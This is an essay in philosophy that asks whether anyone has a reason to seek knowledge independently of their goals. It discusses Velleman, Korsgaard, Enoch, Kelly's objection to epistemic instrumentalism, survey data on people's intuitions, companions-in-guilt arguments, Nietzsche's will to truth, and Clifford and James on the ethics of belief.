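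A constructivist might be satisfied with the belief. On that view, what is valuable for a person follows from what she already values, so if everyone who makes assertions has to value some truths, then some truths are valuable for all of them. Stern similarly says of ethics in general that showing we must regard something as valuable is worth more if values depend on us. Finnis's argument may therefore be more useful to constructivists than to people who share his belief in objective goods. It still doesn't show that the truths Ben has to value include any about dinosaurs.

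### What belief aims at

Even if Ben makes no assertions about the value of truth, he can't avoid having beliefs. Some philosophers think truth is the aim of belief itself. David Velleman holds that to believe something is to regard it as true with the aim of doing so only if it is true. This is how he distinguishes believing from imagining. A woman on a train makes a mistake if she believes she is on a beach, but not if she only imagines it.

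Nishi Shah defends a similar idea by considering what happens when people ask themselves what to believe. If Ben asks whether to believe that it will rain, he will end up asking whether it will rain. He can't settle the matter by thinking that a dry day would be more pleasant. According to Ralph Wedgwood, a belief is correct if and only if what the person believes is true, and this standard explains the other standards for belief, such as the standard that people should believe what their evidence supports.

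Beliefs don't literally aim at anything, as Pascal Engel points out. Carter, in *The Epistemic Point of View*, reports Engel's view that the metaphor stands for a norm:

> For any claim, a person ought to believe it only if it is true.

Engel thinks this norm is part of the concept of belief, so anyone who attributes a belief to herself must recognise, at least tacitly, that the norm applies. If so, it applies to Ben whatever his goals are.

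But the words "only if" limit how far Anna can rely on the norm. Suppose Ben has 1,000 beliefs, 10 of them false, while Anna has 10,000, 500 of them false. Anna has 9,500 true beliefs to Ben's 990, yet she violates the norm 500 times to his 10. Both could comply perfectly by giving up their false beliefs, without having to find anything out.

Michael Lynch's version of the norm is that it is correct, other things being equal, to believe a claim if and only if it is true. By this standard it would be correct for Ben to believe the truth about the extinction. But "correct" could mean either that he may believe it or that he ought to. If it means he may, he does nothing wrong by having no opinion. If it means he ought to, he and everyone else are at fault for every truth they don't believe, including all the ones about dust.

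Lynch also argues that by engaging in inquiry, people commit themselves to truth, the value that governs it. Engel objects that believers can respond to a norm without reflecting on it or adopting it as a goal. When Anna believes that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, her belief is about what happened to the dinosaurs, not about truth in general. Carter agrees, and concludes that even if truth is the fundamental aim of inquiry, this can't be simply because belief aims at truth.

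Lynch's claim is more plausible if we apply it only to inquiry. Someone who opens a drawer without caring what is in it isn't inquiring into its contents, so wanting the answer does seem to be part of inquiring. But people can take up or ignore most questions one at a time. When Ben looks for his keys, he wants to know where they are, and he can want this without wanting to know anything else.

### What action aims at

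Christine Korsgaard and Velleman look for aims built into action, which is even harder to avoid than inquiry. Philosophers call this approach constitutivism because it tries to derive norms from what constitutes an action.

Korsgaard compares actions to houses. A house is a building for sheltering people, so a house that lets in the rain is a bad house by a standard that comes with being a house. She thinks actions are similarly defective if they fail to do what actions are for. In her view, a person uses action to make herself into a single agent rather than a heap of competing impulses, and to succeed she must follow the principles of practical reason. If Anna went to the library every evening and tried to forget everything she had read on the way home, she would be working against herself. But Ben's life on the sofa may be perfectly unified, perhaps more so than Anna's.

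Stern sets out an earlier argument of Korsgaard's that starts from choice. It goes roughly like this:

1. To choose something rationally, a person must regard it as good.
2. She can't regard it as good in itself, but only as good because it satisfies her needs or desires.
3. She can't think that satisfying her needs or desires makes it good unless she regards herself as valuable.
4. So anyone who chooses rationally must regard herself as valuable.

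For example, someone who rationally chooses a piece of chocolate cake must think it matters whether she gets what she wants or needs. A realist about value would reject the second step, and so would Anna if she thinks knowledge is good in itself. Even if the argument works, it applies to Ben's choice of the sofa as much as to Anna's choice of the library, and its conclusion is that they should value people.

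Velleman's account of action looks more promising for Anna, because he thinks action aims at a kind of knowledge. He asks us to imagine walking up Fifth Avenue and suddenly having no idea why. Most people would stop until they remembered. Velleman takes this to show that people want to understand what they are doing, and he thinks this desire helps distinguish acting from merely moving. On his view, agents choose what would make sense to them, given their motives and circumstances.

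If Velleman is right, even Ben seeks some knowledge whenever he acts, but it is knowledge about himself, and he can get it with little effort. A man who likes comfort and lies down on a sofa can easily understand why he did it. Anna, who gives up her evenings for a question that makes no difference to her life, may find her behaviour harder to explain. Velleman's account could give Ben a reason to look into his motives, for instance to ask why he refuses to listen to a recording of himself singing, but it gives him no reason to study fossils.

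### Why be an agent?

David Enoch, who thinks normative truths do not depend on us, attacked this approach in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose constitutivists have shown that nobody counts as an agent without aiming at self-understanding. Someone could reply that he is happy to be a "shmagent", someone very like an agent but without that aim. What he does may not count as action, but he sees no reason to care. Similarly, a man whose roof leaks could admit that he has built a bad house, or no house at all, and say he never wanted a house.

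Enoch also makes the point with chess. Trying to checkmate your opponent may be part of what it is to play chess, but this gives you a reason to try only if you have a reason to play. The constitutivist therefore seems to need a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, and it is hard to see how the nature of agency could provide one.

We can ask the same question about belief. Ben's opinion of his singing voice feels like a conviction and affects what he does at parties, but he keeps it because it is pleasant. If Velleman told him that it was a defective belief, or not a belief at all, Ben could reply that he would rather have it than a proper belief. This alternative to believing is less strange than a shmagent, because many people seem to have a few opinions like Ben's.

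Luca Ferrero replied to Enoch in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009) that agency is unlike chess. Someone who has stopped playing chess can consider whether to start again, but someone who has stopped being an agent can't consider whether to become one again, because only agents consider reasons and decide what to do. So anyone who seriously asks "Why should I be an agent?" is already one. People also have to be agents to take up other pursuits. Ferrero accepts that a person can end her own agency, for example by killing herself, but if she weighs the reasons and decides to do it, she is acting as an agent until the end.

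Enoch answers that being unable to avoid an activity doesn't give anyone a reason to do it well. A man stuck in a chess game he could never leave might still wonder why he should try to win instead of just pushing the pieces around. And even if a shmagent could not put the question to us, we could still ask whether the aims that come with agency give anyone reasons. As with Finnis's sceptic, the objection could be correct even if nobody is in a position to press it.

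Ferrero can point out that any reason Enoch might ask for would have to be a reason for some agent, so no agent can stand outside agency to decide whether to accept its aims. This is a good reply to someone who wants to judge agency from outside. It is less clear that the reply explains why aims nobody chose or can give up should count as reasons and not just as facts about what we are like.

Anna does not need to settle this, because even if Ferrero is right, Ben already has the aims that nobody can escape. He wants to know what he is doing and why, he can't hold a belief while regarding it as false, and when he asks a question he wants to know the answer. To justify Anna's goal in this way, a constitutivist would have to show that nobody can avoid wanting to learn more about subjects that make no difference to their lives, but Ben spends every evening without wanting to.

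These aims could still give a person some reason to learn more about questions on which she already has opinions. If belief aims at truth and Anna starts to doubt that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, she has to look at the evidence again or stop believing it. She has opinions about many things, so she will often have to make this choice, and because she is curious, she will usually look. Suppose Ben says that a volcano probably killed the dinosaurs, and Anna gives him a good reason to doubt it. He could look it up, but he could also say that he has no idea and not look into it any further.

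## Do reasons for belief hold whatever a person's goals are?

Suppose Ben happens to hear a geologist on the radio give good evidence that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, including a crater and a worldwide layer of clay. He never wanted to know what killed them, and he still doesn't care. But it would be odd to say that he has no reason to believe it was an asteroid.

An epistemic reason is a reason to believe something that comes from evidence of its truth. If Ben has such a reason here, even though the belief serves none of his goals, then some norms do not depend on what people want. Humeans could accept this, because their view is about reasons for action, but they could no longer reject objective reasons to pursue knowledge by claiming that no reason of any kind holds regardless of a person's goals. It would also weaken Mackie's argument that objective values are too strange to exist,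 since reasons for belief would exist despite being strange in the same way.

### Kelly's objection

Epistemic instrumentalists hold that epistemic reasons apply to us only because believing truly serves some goal. Brössel, Eder and Huber, in *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, quote W. V. Quine's remark that the theory of how people ought to form beliefs is "a branch of engineering". An engineer can tell you how to build a bridge that will stand, but this gives you no reason to build one unless you want to get across. The view appeals to philosophers who want to explain all norms by the relation between means and ends, which seems unmysterious.

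In 2003 the American philosopher Thomas Kelly argued against it with an example about himself. He does not care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed. He would as soon have no belief about it as a true one, and does not even prefer a true belief to a false one. If he stumbles on strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he nevertheless has a strong reason to believe it. He would have had exactly the same reason if he had gone looking for the evidence because he wanted to know. His argument runs roughly as follows:

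1. If epistemic instrumentalism is true, a person has an epistemic reason to believe something only if believing the truth about it would serve one of her goals.
2. Believing the truth about Russell's handedness would serve none of Kelly's goals.
3. If Kelly comes across strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he has an epistemic reason to believe it.
4. So epistemic instrumentalism is false.

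Kelly's other example is a film he has not seen yet. He avoids finding out how it ends, so he wants to avoid believing the truth about the ending. If a stranger blurts out the ending, Kelly still has a reason to believe what the stranger said. An instrumentalist could say that Kelly wants the truth about everything, but that his wish for suspense outweighs that goal. But *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout for a philosophy course, points out that it is hard to see what competing goal there could be in the Russell example.

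Someone might also reply that belief aims at truth, so anyone with an opinion about Russell has the goal of getting it right. Kelly compares this to arguing that because hearts have the aim of pumping blood, everyone with a heart has the goal of having one that pumps blood. The reply also does not cover people who have the evidence but have not yet formed an opinion.

Philosophers call this the "too few reasons" objection, because instrumentalism seems to imply that people have fewer reasons for belief than they do. Willoughby, who defends a form of instrumentalism, says in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism* that the objection is widely accepted.

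### Is there a goal that Kelly has overlooked?

Most instrumentalists reply that some relevant goal is present after all. Schroeder, for example, argues that no error is entirely safe, even one about Jupiter's moons. But this argument would give Kelly only a weak reason for his belief about Russell, since a mistake about Russell is very unlikely ever to harm him. Kelly's reason is strong, because his evidence is strong. Schroeder could distinguish how strongly the evidence supports a belief from how much it matters to get the question right, but then something other than Kelly's goals has to explain the strength of the evidence.

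Christopher Cowie and Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen appeal instead to the goals a person *ought* to have. In Steglich-Petersen's version, evidence alone only permits a person to believe something. She ought to believe it if she also has a practical reason to want the truth about it. In his example, a gardener may have a strong practical reason to find out whether a chemical lawn-repair kit harms the environment, and therefore a reason to believe that it does if the evidence points that way. If nobody has a practical reason to care which hand Russell used, Steglich-Petersen accepts that Kelly does nothing seriously wrong by ignoring the evidence.

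Cowie (2014), in *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity*, adds a positive argument for instrumentalism. Following the evidence is useful, and people have reasons to follow it. He thinks this is an embarrassing coincidence unless the usefulness explains the reasons. An opponent can answer that following the evidence is useful because evidence points to the truth, and the truth is usually useful. But Cowie can still ask why there should happen to be a separate norm in favour of following the evidence.

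Anna will want to know what makes it true that someone ought to have a goal. If this depends on what the person already wants, Kelly's objection applies again, because we can imagine a man whose desires give him no reason to care about Russell. If it doesn't, some reasons to have goals don't come from anyone's desires, which Humeans deny. Müller and Díaz report that Steglich-Petersen acknowledges his view is harder to fit into a purely scientific picture of the world.

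Michelle Dyke bases reasons for belief on the goals of groups. On her view, societies develop standards for belief because they want accurate beliefs, and individuals have reason to follow these standards because they are members. Ben would then have reason to believe the geologist because his society wants accurate beliefs, whether or not he does. This explains why such reasons seem independent of what a particular person wants. But Owen Wingrave's family was also a group with definite aims, and Williams thought its pride gave him no reason to become a soldier. Anyone who agrees with Williams needs to explain why group membership matters for belief but not in Owen's case.

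Dyke (2024), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the problem of epistemic blame*, argues that most forms of instrumentalism face a further problem, because people can deserve blame for how they form their beliefs. Someone who fails to do what their own goals require may well seem foolish, but it is less clear why this alone would entitle others to blame them.

### What the evidence supports and what a person ought to believe

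Adam Leite answers Kelly by challenging the third step of the argument. He distinguishes what a person's evidence supports from what she ought to believe. He says that forming a belief is doing something, and that for many claims it would be pointless to form one, however strong the evidence.

Kelly replied that if these questions were separate, it shouldn't sound odd to say, "I have overwhelming evidence that it's raining, but no reason to think that it's raining," yet it does. Brössel and colleagues explain the oddity without giving up instrumentalism. They think truth is the default goal of belief, so people talking about what to believe normally assume that everyone present has it. On their account, evidence gives a reason to believe something *given* the goal of believing the truth about it. They compare this with a financial reason to buy a lottery ticket. There is such a reason whenever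 buying the ticket would raise a person's expected winnings, but it is a reason for her only if she wants the money.

They test the account on a man who has strong evidence that his wife is unfaithful but knows that believing she is faithful would best serve his goals. They would say that believing she is unfaithful would be epistemically rational, but that he has no actual reason to believe it. Kelly would say that the man does have a reason but would rather not face it. Both sides agree about what the evidence shows and what the man wants, so part of their dispute is about the word "reason".

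Leite is right that it would be absurd to tell Ben he ought to form a belief about each of the countless claims the radio programme gave him evidence for, such as that the geologist said more than 40 words. But Kelly needs only the weaker claim that *if* Ben takes a view on one of these questions, he should not go against strong evidence. Concluding that Russell was right-handed despite strong evidence that he was left-handed looks like a mistake, even for someone who does not care at all. Steglich-Petersen's permissions raise the same difficulty. If evidence permits Ben to think that Russell was left-handed but not that he was right-handed, an instrumentalist still has to explain why, when Ben's goals favour neither belief.

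### Two surveys

Since Kelly's objection relies on a judgement about examples, it matters whether people who have no theory to defend make the same judgement. Müller and Díaz asked 189 people in the United States, and then another 301. Each participant read one of three stories:

- Nancy has no desire to know the official beverage of Delaware. A friend she knows to be very reliable grabs her by the shoulders and tells her it is milk.
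- Francine has no interest in where the trees in her park came from. She passes a sign saying that a family called Wagner gave one of them to the city.
- Romy has no desire to know the 323rd entry in the Wichita phone directory. She can't help overhearing two strangers settle a bet by agreeing that it is Alfred Jules Ayer.

The participants first said whether four statements about the story were true. These statements checked whether they accepted the conditions of Kelly's objection.

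| Statement about Nancy, Francine or Romy | Kelly's answer | People who disagreed, first study (of 189) | People who disagreed, second study (of 301) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is interested in finding out the truth about it | False | 13 | 20 |
| She prefers true beliefs about it to false ones | False | 69 | 106 |
| She has other goals that true beliefs about it would promote | False | 24 | 61 |
| She has access to reliable information about it | True | 50 | 65 |

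In each study, about 58% of participants disagreed with Kelly on at least one statement. They disagreed most often about whether the character preferred true beliefs to false ones. The stories may partly explain this, since a woman with no desire to know something could still prefer not to be wrong about it. But the answers also suggest that the complete indifference Kelly describes is rare, or at least hard to imagine.

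To find out whether people shared Kelly's verdict, Müller and Díaz excluded everyone who disagreed with him about the character's interest, her preference for truth or her information. They kept those who thought that true beliefs would promote her other goals, because many instrumentalists think so too. This left 88 people in the first study and 152 in the second, although some of the reported tests use slightly smaller groups. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, agreement that the character *ought* to believe what she had heard or read averaged 5.50 in the first study and 5.63 in the second. So those who accepted the main conditions tended to agree with Kelly, but these averages exclude about half of the original participants.

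The researchers also asked people how much they agreed with statements representing the different explanations of this verdict. The table shows how strongly agreement with each statement correlated with agreement that the character ought to believe. A correlation of 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one.

| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| She should prefer to follow the available information (Cowie, Steglich-Petersen) | 0.55 | 0.39 |
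| Her social group benefits from this or values it (Dyke) | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Otherwise she might make bad decisions later (Kornblith) | 0.05 | Not asked |
| Otherwise she might form other false beliefs (Schroeder) | 0.13 | Not asked |
| She ought to follow the information whatever anyone prefers (Kelly) | 0.38 | 0.27 |

When the researchers considered all the explanations together, only the first predicted the verdict in either study. They conclude that people's answers best fit the idea that epistemic reasons depend on the goals a person should have.

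This may be reading too much into the numbers. "She should prefer to believe in line with the available information" is very close to "she ought to believe what she was told", so people who accept one will tend to accept the other, however they explain it. Accepting the first also leaves open why she should have the preference. Müller and Díaz consider whether participants thought she should have it because everyone ought to follow the evidence. They think this unlikely, partly because people agreed less with the statement that she ought to follow the information whatever anyone prefers. They did agree with it less in the first study, by 4.39 to 4.99 on average, but in the second they agreed with it slightly more, by 4.82 to 4.70. The results support Kelly's verdict better than they support any particular explanation of it.

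### Companions in guilt

Mackie himself suggested that believers in objective value should answer his argument from queerness by looking for "companions in guilt", other things that are just as strange but that nobody is willing to give up. Hilary Putnam was an early defender of the idea that standards of reasonable belief are such a companion, and Terence Cuneo developed the argument in *The Normative Web* (2007).

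*The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2023) sets out both sides in three lines each. A *categorical* norm is one that applies to people whatever they want. The error theorist, who thinks that moral judgements try to state facts and always fail, argues like this:

1. Moral realism implies that there are categorical norms.
2. There are no categorical norms.
3. So moral realism is false.

The realist replies:

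1. Norms about what to believe are categorical.
2. There are norms about what to believe.
3. So there are categorical norms.

The reply contradicts the error theorist's second premise. Kelly's examples support the reply's own first premise. Its second is hard to deny because, as Cowie and Rowland explain in *Introduction*, if there were no reasons to believe anything, there would be no reason to believe the error theory. They also stress that the reply shows only that an argument against moral realism fails, not that any moral claim is true. Anna could use the same reply against someone who says that nothing can be worth knowing independently of what people want, but that would not show that anything is worth knowing.

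#### Denying that the cases are alike

Chris Heathwood denies that reasons for belief are as strange as moral reasons are supposed to be. On his view, calling a belief reasonable may just mean that the evidence makes it likely, which is an ordinary fact about probability. No ordinary fact seems equally plausible as an account of moral wrongness. But someone who accepts that the evidence makes an asteroid likely can still ask, as Leite does, whether Ben ought to believe in one. If the fact about probability does not answer this question, Heathwood has described the evidence but not the norm that tells Ben what to believe. If it does, then an ordinary fact gives people reasons regardless of what they want, and a naturalist realist about value can ask why other ordinary facts could not do the same.

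Jonas Olson has tried two other ways of explaining reasons for belief in ordinary terms. At first he traced them to people's desires or to the norms of roles and activities. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* raises much the same objection to this as Korsgaard and Hampton raised to Humeans. If you want to pass a logic exam tomorrow, you have a reason to open the logic book tonight, however much you also want to watch television. The paper argues that your wanting to pass *favours* reading the book, and that this favouring relation does not itself depend on your desires, so the strange element remains. Olson could reply, as Finlay does, that there is nothing to explain beyond the fact that the book serves the goal.

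In *Moral and Epistemic Error Theory* (2018), Olson thinks the function of belief can explain norms of belief, although no function explains moral norms. On this view, a belief that goes against the evidence is defective in the way a blunt knife is. This account posits nothing strange, but Ben can ask Olson, as he could ask Velleman, why he should mind having a defective belief.

Cowie has argued that error theorists should generally be suspicious of categorical norms but can make an exception for norms of belief, because denying them is self-defeating. Like Enoch, he draws on the argument that science cannot do without numbers, which some philosophers accept even though they distrust other abstract objects.

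*The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* replies with a story about Alice, who believes in neither ghosts nor ghouls because they are spooky and nothing spooky exists. When science shows that ghosts exist, Alice accepts them but still rejects ghouls on the ground that nothing spooky exists. She clearly can't use that reason anymore. She could say instead that spooky things are rare, but the paper argues that it makes no sense to call categorical norms rare, as if someone could count them. This seems too quick, because Alice might want her theory to contain as few spooky things as possible, which does not require counting them. But the strangeness of objective value would then be only one consideration against it, rather than proof that it could not exist.

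Cowie has also posed a general dilemma for such arguments. If the grounds for believing in norms of belief also support moral norms, a realist can appeal to those grounds directly, without the comparison to belief. If they don't, the two cases are not alike. The example of Alice's ghosts suggests an answer, since a single exception refutes a ban whether or not the evidence for ghosts is also evidence for ghouls. Cosker-Rowland (2015) defends the argument against Cowie. Das (2017), in *Bad News for Moral Error Theorists*, argues that on error theorists' own account of moral reasons, there is a strong case that moral reasons are categorical in the troublesome sense if and only if epistemic reasons are.

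#### Accepting an error theory of both

An error theorist can also argue in the opposite direction. If moral norms and norms of belief either both exist or both don't, and there are no moral norms, then there are no norms of belief either. Olson's earlier view was a mild version of this, since he rejected irreducible reasons for belief but kept the ones he could trace to desires and roles. Bart Streumer goes further and defends an error theory of all normative judgements, though he also argues that nobody can believe it.

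Streumer's theory could be true even if nobody can believe it, but he can't tell anyone that they *ought* to accept his conclusion.

*No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2025) responds to recent objections to one way of rejecting the argument. It concludes that these objections will do little to persuade people who already disbelieve in categorical norms. This is probably true. Likewise, someone who is surer that Ben has a reason to believe the geologist than of any general principle about what norms can exist will give up the principle. The most promising reply to her is a good instrumentalist explanation of Ben's reason, so the argument depends heavily on how well the replies to Kelly succeed.

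Other philosophers have used prudence as the companion, for example in *Prudential Parity Objections to the Moral Error Theory*. Prudential reasons concern a person's own good. Parfit, for example, thinks everyone has a reason to avoid future agony. Prudence is closer to Anna's concerns because a prudential reason can favour wanting or doing something, whereas Ben's evidence favours only a belief.

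### Believing and finding out

Suppose Kelly is right, and evidence gives people reasons for belief whatever their goals. It is tempting to argue as follows:

1. Whatever a person's goals are, strong evidence for a claim gives her a reason to believe it.
2. So whatever a person's goals are, she has a reason to look for evidence.

Kelly's case of the film is a counterexample. Once the stranger has told Kelly the ending, he has a reason to believe it. Before that, he had no reason to find out the ending and a good reason not to. Similarly, someone who has made a promise has a reason to keep it, but this gives nobody a reason to make promises.

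Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, shows how far reasons for believing something can differ from reasons for investigating it. He imagines someone who at every moment believes exactly what her evidence supports, but chooses which questions to investigate by asking what it would be useful or pleasant to believe. She keeps looking when the present evidence is unwelcome, in the hope that it will improve, and stops when it is welcome. Over time, she will probably end up with more agreeable beliefs than an impartial inquirer would, without ever having believed anything against her evidence. Ordinary people do this too. A worried parent who can't sleep phones to check that a child has arrived safely, in order to be able to believe it.

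Ben could treat his singing voice this way. Suppose his evidence makes him 80% confident that he sings well, and he could listen to a recording. He thinks there is a 75% chance that it will sound good, which would raise his confidence to 95%, and a 25% chance that it will sound bad, which would lower it to 35%. On average he expects to end up where he started, because 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 35% = 80%. He may still decide that the likely small gain in pleasure is not worth the risk of a large loss. If he doesn't listen and stays 80% confident, his belief fits the evidence he has. But he can't be 80% confident while expecting that the recording would, on average, lower his confidence. If he avoids it because he is fairly sure it will embarrass him, he already has evidence that he sings badly and should believe accordingly.

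So norms of evidence allow some criticism of Ben that does not depend on his goals. If his friends wince whenever he sings and he still thinks he sings beautifully, he is believing against his evidence, even if the belief makes him happy. These norms also support one part of what Anna wants, which is to hold her beliefs on good grounds. But Ben can satisfy them completely and still know much less than she does.

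Philosophers call reasons for acts of inquiry *zetetic*, from the Greek word for seeking. Jane Friedman has pointed out that norms of inquiry can conflict with norms for belief. If Anna wants to finish a difficult paper about the extinction, she should ignore the conversation at the next table, even though it gives her evidence for many conclusions she would be entitled to draw. *An instrumentalist unification of zetetic and epistemic reasons* tries to remove the conflict by deriving both kinds of reason from the principle that reasons for an end are also reasons for the means to it. If that is right, a reason for Ben to inquire into the extinction has to come from a reason to want the answer, which is what Anna was trying to establish.

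The surveys do not supply that reason either. Participants rated statements about believing in line with information that Nancy, Francine and Romy already had. Nobody asked them whether Romy should have bought a phone directory, or whether Francine should go back to the park and read the signs on the other trees. The ratings therefore do not directly test Müller and Díaz's suggestion that participants saw practical reasons for the characters to find out the truth.

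## Does an unconditional commitment to truth rest on a moral premise?

None of the arguments so far gives Ben a reason to take up inquiry for its own sake, perhaps because nearly all of them try to do without moral premises. The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche thought that people who want the truth at any price have a moral motive, whether they know it or not. Finnis, by contrast, thinks people grasp the value of knowledge before they make any moral judgment. If Nietzsche is right, someone who has given up on morality should ask why he still cares so much about truth.

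### Nietzsche on truth at any price

Nietzsche argues that science, too, rests on a faith (*The Gay Science*, section 344, *In what way we, too, are still pious*, added in 1887). He starts from the rule that a conviction may enter science only as a hypothesis, which scientists can test and drop. He suggests that nobody would adopt this rule without already being convinced that nothing is more necessary than truth.

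He calls this faith the unconditional will to truth. Jenkins (2012), in *Nietzsche's Questions Concerning the Will to Truth*, describes it as a commitment to believe in line with evidence and argument on every subject, and to put this above every other commitment. A character in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* falls short of this because he is scrupulous only about the brain of the leech, and so never has to examine beliefs he would hate to lose.

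Nietzsche's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Some people want the truth unconditionally.
2. They want it either to avoid falling for falsehoods or because they are resolved not to deceive.
3. Someone who wants only to avoid falling for falsehoods is being prudent, because she thinks falsehoods are harmful.
4. Truth and untruth both constantly prove useful, so prudence could not have produced an unconditional commitment to truth.
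5. So these people must be resolved not to deceive, not even themselves.
6. That resolve is moral.

To support the last step, Nietzsche asks why anyone would refuse to deceive when life seems to favor deceivers. He suggests that the refusal might be slightly crazy chivalry or something worse, a principle hostile to life. Nietzsche traces the refusal to the belief, shared by Plato and Christianity, that truth is divine. He thinks scientists who no longer believe in God, himself included, still rely on this belief about truth.

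Nietzsche returned to the subject in *On the Genealogy of Morals*, also published in 1887. There he describes atheists who pride themselves on their intellectual honesty as the latest and most refined representatives of the Christian ideal of self-denial. In his view, their unquestioning faith in truth ties them to that ideal, though they think they have escaped it. He complains that no philosopher has noticed that the will to truth needs a justification, and he proposes questioning the value of truth as an experiment. He doesn't claim to know how the experiment will turn out. Many commentators read him as recommending a particular attitude to truth, but Jenkins argues that his criticism leaves open whether a person ought to pursue it.

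### Are there only two motives?

Anna's motive is missing from the second step. She opens a book about the extinction because she is curious, not to guard against falsehoods or keep a resolution to be honest. Nietzsche could reply that curiosity is never unconditional, since people are curious about some things and not others, and they usually stop when the answer would mean too great a sacrifice.

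That is a fair reply about ordinary curiosity, but people sometimes sacrifice everything to a passion they don't regard as a moral duty. A mountaineer may lose his marriage, his savings and his health to climbing, and an inquirer could pursue truth in the same way.

The people Nietzsche describes are convinced that everything else matters less than truth, whereas the mountaineer may admit that his marriage mattered more than any summit. So the commitment Nietzsche describes does include a normative premise. But that premise need not be moral, because someone could believe that truth is the best thing in the world, as others believe beauty is, without thinking that people who ignore it have done wrong or let anyone down.

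Jenkins finds two gaps in the argument against prudence. First, seeking the truth about everything may be the best policy even if some errors are useful, because a person cannot pick out the useful errors without gathering evidence that may undermine them. Second, people miscalculate, so even if an unconditional commitment to truth is imprudent, those who first made it may have thought it was prudent.

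William James, in *On Pragmatism and the Will to Believe*, made nearly the opposite claim to Nietzsche's. He said that if true ideas did no good in life, people would never have come to see truth as precious or its pursuit as a duty. Nietzsche could accept that usefulness explains why people respect truth, but deny that it explains why anyone would want truth whatever the consequences.

The fifth step has a different problem. As Jenkins points out, a duty not to deceive forbids only intentional deception, while the will to truth requires a person to do everything she can to rid herself of false beliefs. Someone who neglects this will probably pick up errors and pass some on, but unintentionally. If Ben resolves never to deceive anyone, including himself, he can keep that resolution perfectly while sitting on the sofa with no opinion about the dinosaurs. So even if Anna accepted the moral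 premise that Nietzsche attributes to her, it would support her commitment to honesty much better than it would support her reading.

### A better version of Nietzsche's argument

Jenkins thinks that Nietzsche's other writings supply a better argument. Someone who puts truth above everything must think either that truth is worth more than whatever she loses by pursuing it, or that pursuing it will benefit her in the long run. To be confident that it always will, she has to assume that the world is arranged for our benefit, and there is no good evidence for that. A Christian could at least say that God had arranged it, and a Platonist that knowledge brings us closer to what is supremely good, but modern atheists have kept the commitment without the beliefs that made sense of it.

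On this reading, the will to truth is moral because it gives people's suffering a purpose. Nietzsche thought human beings could not bear to suffer for no purpose and would take up almost any goal to avoid doing so. Christianity gave them a goal that seemed to come from the world itself and made sense of their self-denial. The pursuit of truth can do the same for an atheist, who gives up comforting beliefs and suspends judgement on questions he longs to settle.

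This may well be true of some scholars, but it is a claim about psychology, and Nietzsche offers little evidence that it is true of all of them. It also relies on a very broad sense of "moral". Faith in historical progress could relieve the same anxiety, but few people would therefore call "history is progressing" a moral claim. An atheist could also believe that truth objectively matters more than anything else. He would have to answer doubts like Street's about how anyone could know this, but he would not need to believe in God.

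Jenkins adds that the will to truth, so understood, undermines itself. Someone who is honest about everything will eventually ask why she wants the truth so badly, and if the answer is an unsupported faith, she must give that faith up to remain honest. Pursuing the truth will then no longer relieve her anxiety. But she may still want to know things, and the discovery gives her no reason to stop unless relief was all she wanted.

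### Clifford's shipowner

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William K. Clifford is open about his moral premise. He describes a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The shipowner has heard doubts about whether she is seaworthy, and an overhaul would be expensive. He tells himself that she has survived many voyages, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that he shouldn't suspect honest builders. Eventually he sincerely believes the ship is safe. She sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

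Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of his passengers' deaths, because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him." The shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, since he would have formed his belief in the same way. Clifford concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

An obvious objection is that the shipowner was wrong to send the ship, not to believe that she was sound, since he could have felt certain and still had her inspected. Clifford agrees that he should have had her inspected, but replies that people who hold a belief, or even want to hold it, cannot investigate it as fairly as people who are in doubt.

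Clifford uses two claims about consequences to extend his argument from the emigrants, whose lives were at stake, to beliefs that endanger nobody, such as Ben's good opinion of his singing. The first is that every belief affects other beliefs and spreads to other people, so even a villager talking in an alehouse may help to keep a superstition alive. The second is that people become more credulous every time they believe something because it is comforting. Clifford compares this with a theft that does no harm to the victim but still makes the thief dishonest.

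Both claims seem exaggerated. Ben's vanity about his voice probably makes him a little more likely to flatter himself in other ways, but plenty of vain singers are careful about brakes and medicines. If the harm is small, it is hard to see why the belief is *always* wrong rather than just slightly risky.

Even if Clifford is right about every belief, his rule does not require Anna to study dinosaurs. He imagines a busy man who says he has no time to examine the arguments, and answers, "Then he should have no time to believe." Ben could comply by having no opinions on the subject. The shipowner could not do the same, because he had to decide whether to send the ship, and he owed it to his passengers to find out whether it was safe. But a duty of that kind makes knowledge a means of protecting people. A moral premise can therefore justify seeking the truth without justifying it as a fundamental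 goal.

### James on the risk of error

James replied to Clifford in his 1896 lecture "The Will to Believe", reprinted in part in the University of Notre Dame's *Is it ever ok to believe something without sufficient evidence?* He treated believing truths and avoiding errors as separate duties, and said that Clifford had emphasized only the second. James thought that someone who would rather believe nothing forever than believe a falsehood is only expressing a private horror of being a dupe. He compared such a person to a general who tells his soldiers to keep out of battle forever so that nobody gets wounded.

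A simple scoring rule, which is not James's own, illustrates the choice of how to weigh false beliefs against true ones. Anna gains 1 point for a true belief, loses *k* points for a false one, and scores 0 if she suspends judgement. If her credence in a claim is *p*, believing it has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). Suppose her evidence makes her 70% confident that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. If *k* is 1, the threshold is 50%, so she should believe it. If *k* is 4, the threshold is 80%, so she should suspend judgement.

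The evidence about the dinosaurs gives her the 70%, but it doesn't determine *k*. James thought that our "passional life" sets the balance, but he defended believing beyond the evidence only when both options are at least somewhat credible to the person, the stakes are high, and she cannot avoid choosing. Anna can leave the extinction an open question for as long as she likes, so his defence doesn't cover guessing about it. He uses friendship as one example. If I wait for proof that you like me before I treat you warmly, you will probably never like me, whereas trusting that you do may help to make it true.

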